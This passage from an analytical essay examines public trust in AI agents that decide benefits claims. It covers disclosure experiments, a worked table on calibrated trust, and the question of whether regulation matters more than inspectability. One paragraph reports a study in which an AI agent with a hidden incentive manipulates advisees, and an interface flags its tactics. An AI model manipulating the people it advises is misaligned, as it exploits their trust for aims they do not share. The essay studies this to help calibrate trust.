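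The studies also measure trust in different things. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research by Rae in which a label saying that a writer had used AI didn't change how much people trusted the text's quality, but made the writer seem less qualified and less hard-working. An experiment that measured only trust in the text would have found no penalty. Nearly all this evidence also comes from a few rich countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews used American, Dutch and British samples. It also notes that disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising.

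Openness may also matter less than how people fare. The OECD found that satisfaction with administrative services was associated with trust in the civil service that was 5.4 percentage points higher. This is only a correlation, but a claimant who has missed the rent plausibly cares more about getting the money back than about a well-written letter. The government experiments can't settle this, partly because no participant lost real money. Both of Grimmelikhuijsen's scenarios also end badly for the applicant, so they don't test whether a fair result would raise trust more than an explanation would.

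### Raising trust and calibrating it

On O'Neill's view, a campaign to increase trust in AI has the wrong aim if some AI is untrustworthy. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what a system can reliably do.

Suppose two benefits offices each stop 1,000 payments. The first office's agent is wrong in 20 cases and the second's in 200. When neither office explains its decisions, half the claimants accept them and the rest appeal. Both offices then send the same persuasive letter, which describes the agent's careful procedure and raises acceptance to 80%. The last row of the table shows a different letter, which lists the dated facts behind each decision so that claimants can check them. Suppose that with this letter, claimants accept 80% of the correct decisions but only 20% of the wrong ones.

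| What claimants receive | Reliable agent: wrong decisions nobody appeals | Reliable agent: needless appeals | Unreliable agent: wrong decisions nobody appeals | Unreliable agent: needless appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 490 | 100 | 400 |
| Persuasive letter | 16 | 196 | 160 | 160 |
| List of facts | 4 | 196 | 40 | 160 |

In a survey, the persuasive letter would look equally successful at both offices, with acceptance up by 30 points. At the first office, it prevents 294 needless appeals and leaves six more errors uncorrected, which might be a reasonable trade-off. At the second, it prevents 240 needless appeals, but 60 more people don't challenge the loss of money they were owed.

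The list of facts prevents just as many needless appeals as the persuasive letter and leaves far fewer errors uncorrected. Overall acceptance would be about 79% at the first office and 68% at the second, so this letter would score slightly worse than the persuasive one in a survey. Claimants at the second office would also still be too trusting, because they can't tell from the facts of one case that the agent is wrong a fifth of the time. To know that, they would need its error rate from somebody other than the office.

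Real explanations won't separate right from wrong decisions as neatly as this example does. But an experiment would still need to give people explanations of more than one system, tell them when the system is wrong, or test whether they can recognize when it is. Otherwise, higher trust could mean either that people understand the system better or that they have become less cautious.

People do not judge accuracy reliably enough to separate good AI answers from bad ones without help. Glessmer (2025) quotes a study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues, whose title states that people overtrust AI's answers "despite Low Accuracy". Participants rated AI answers, especially the accurate ones, as equal to or better than doctors' answers, but they trusted an answer more when the researchers attributed it to a doctor.

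In at least one experiment, openness lowered trust in an AI agent that didn't deserve it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics while people take advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive. The warnings lowered people's average intention to rely on the advice by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.52). If answers are normally distributed, about 70% of people who didn't see the warnings intended to rely on the advice more than the typical person who did. Ratings of the agent's reliability (d = −0.78) and ethics (d = −0.85) fell further.

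People who knew more trusted the manipulative agent less. Transparency therefore failed by the usual measure, which is whether it raises trust, but it made people's trust better calibrated. Trust in AI in general also declined, both among people who saw the warnings and among those who learned about the manipulation only at the end. Meeting one manipulative agent may be a good reason to be more cautious with others, but the warnings could also have made people too distrustful of honest ones.

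### Would people rather have someone to punish?

Airline passengers board without reading maintenance logs, partly because crashes are rare and perhaps partly because they assume somebody will be held responsible if one happens. On this view, governments that want people to trust AI should put less effort into making it inspectable and more into being able to punish failure.

The closest evidence is an OECD analysis of which opinions about government went with optimism about the state's own use of AI. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately had by far the strongest link to that optimism, stronger than confidence in how the government handles personal data or general trust in the national government.

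That fits the claim but is far from proving it. People who are hopeful about technology may be hopeful about both its use and its regulation. Appropriate regulation also covers much more than punishment, such as testing a system before it is used. The OECD did not ask whether people would trust a system more if they could inspect it, so its figures can't show which of the two matters more.

The experiments don't show which is right either. Grimmelikhuijsen's original result suggests that access alone does little for trust, as the claim predicts, but Fang and colleagues found that it does increase trust.

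People can want AI regulated without trusting their government to do it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people think AI regulation is necessary, while only 43% think existing laws are adequate. In Stanford HAI's figures, Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly less than people in any other country surveyed. Giving a government the power to fine companies won't reassure people who expect it to misuse that power or never use it. The claim that such powers restore trust is therefore more plausible in Singapore than in the United States.

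A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give four groups a description of an AI agent that decides benefits claims, varying whether outside experts can inspect it and whether a regulator can fine the benefits office for its mistakes. They should also vary how often the agent is wrong and let participants see some of its decisions. Otherwise, the regulator's powers might reassure people about a bad agent, just as a persuasive letter would.
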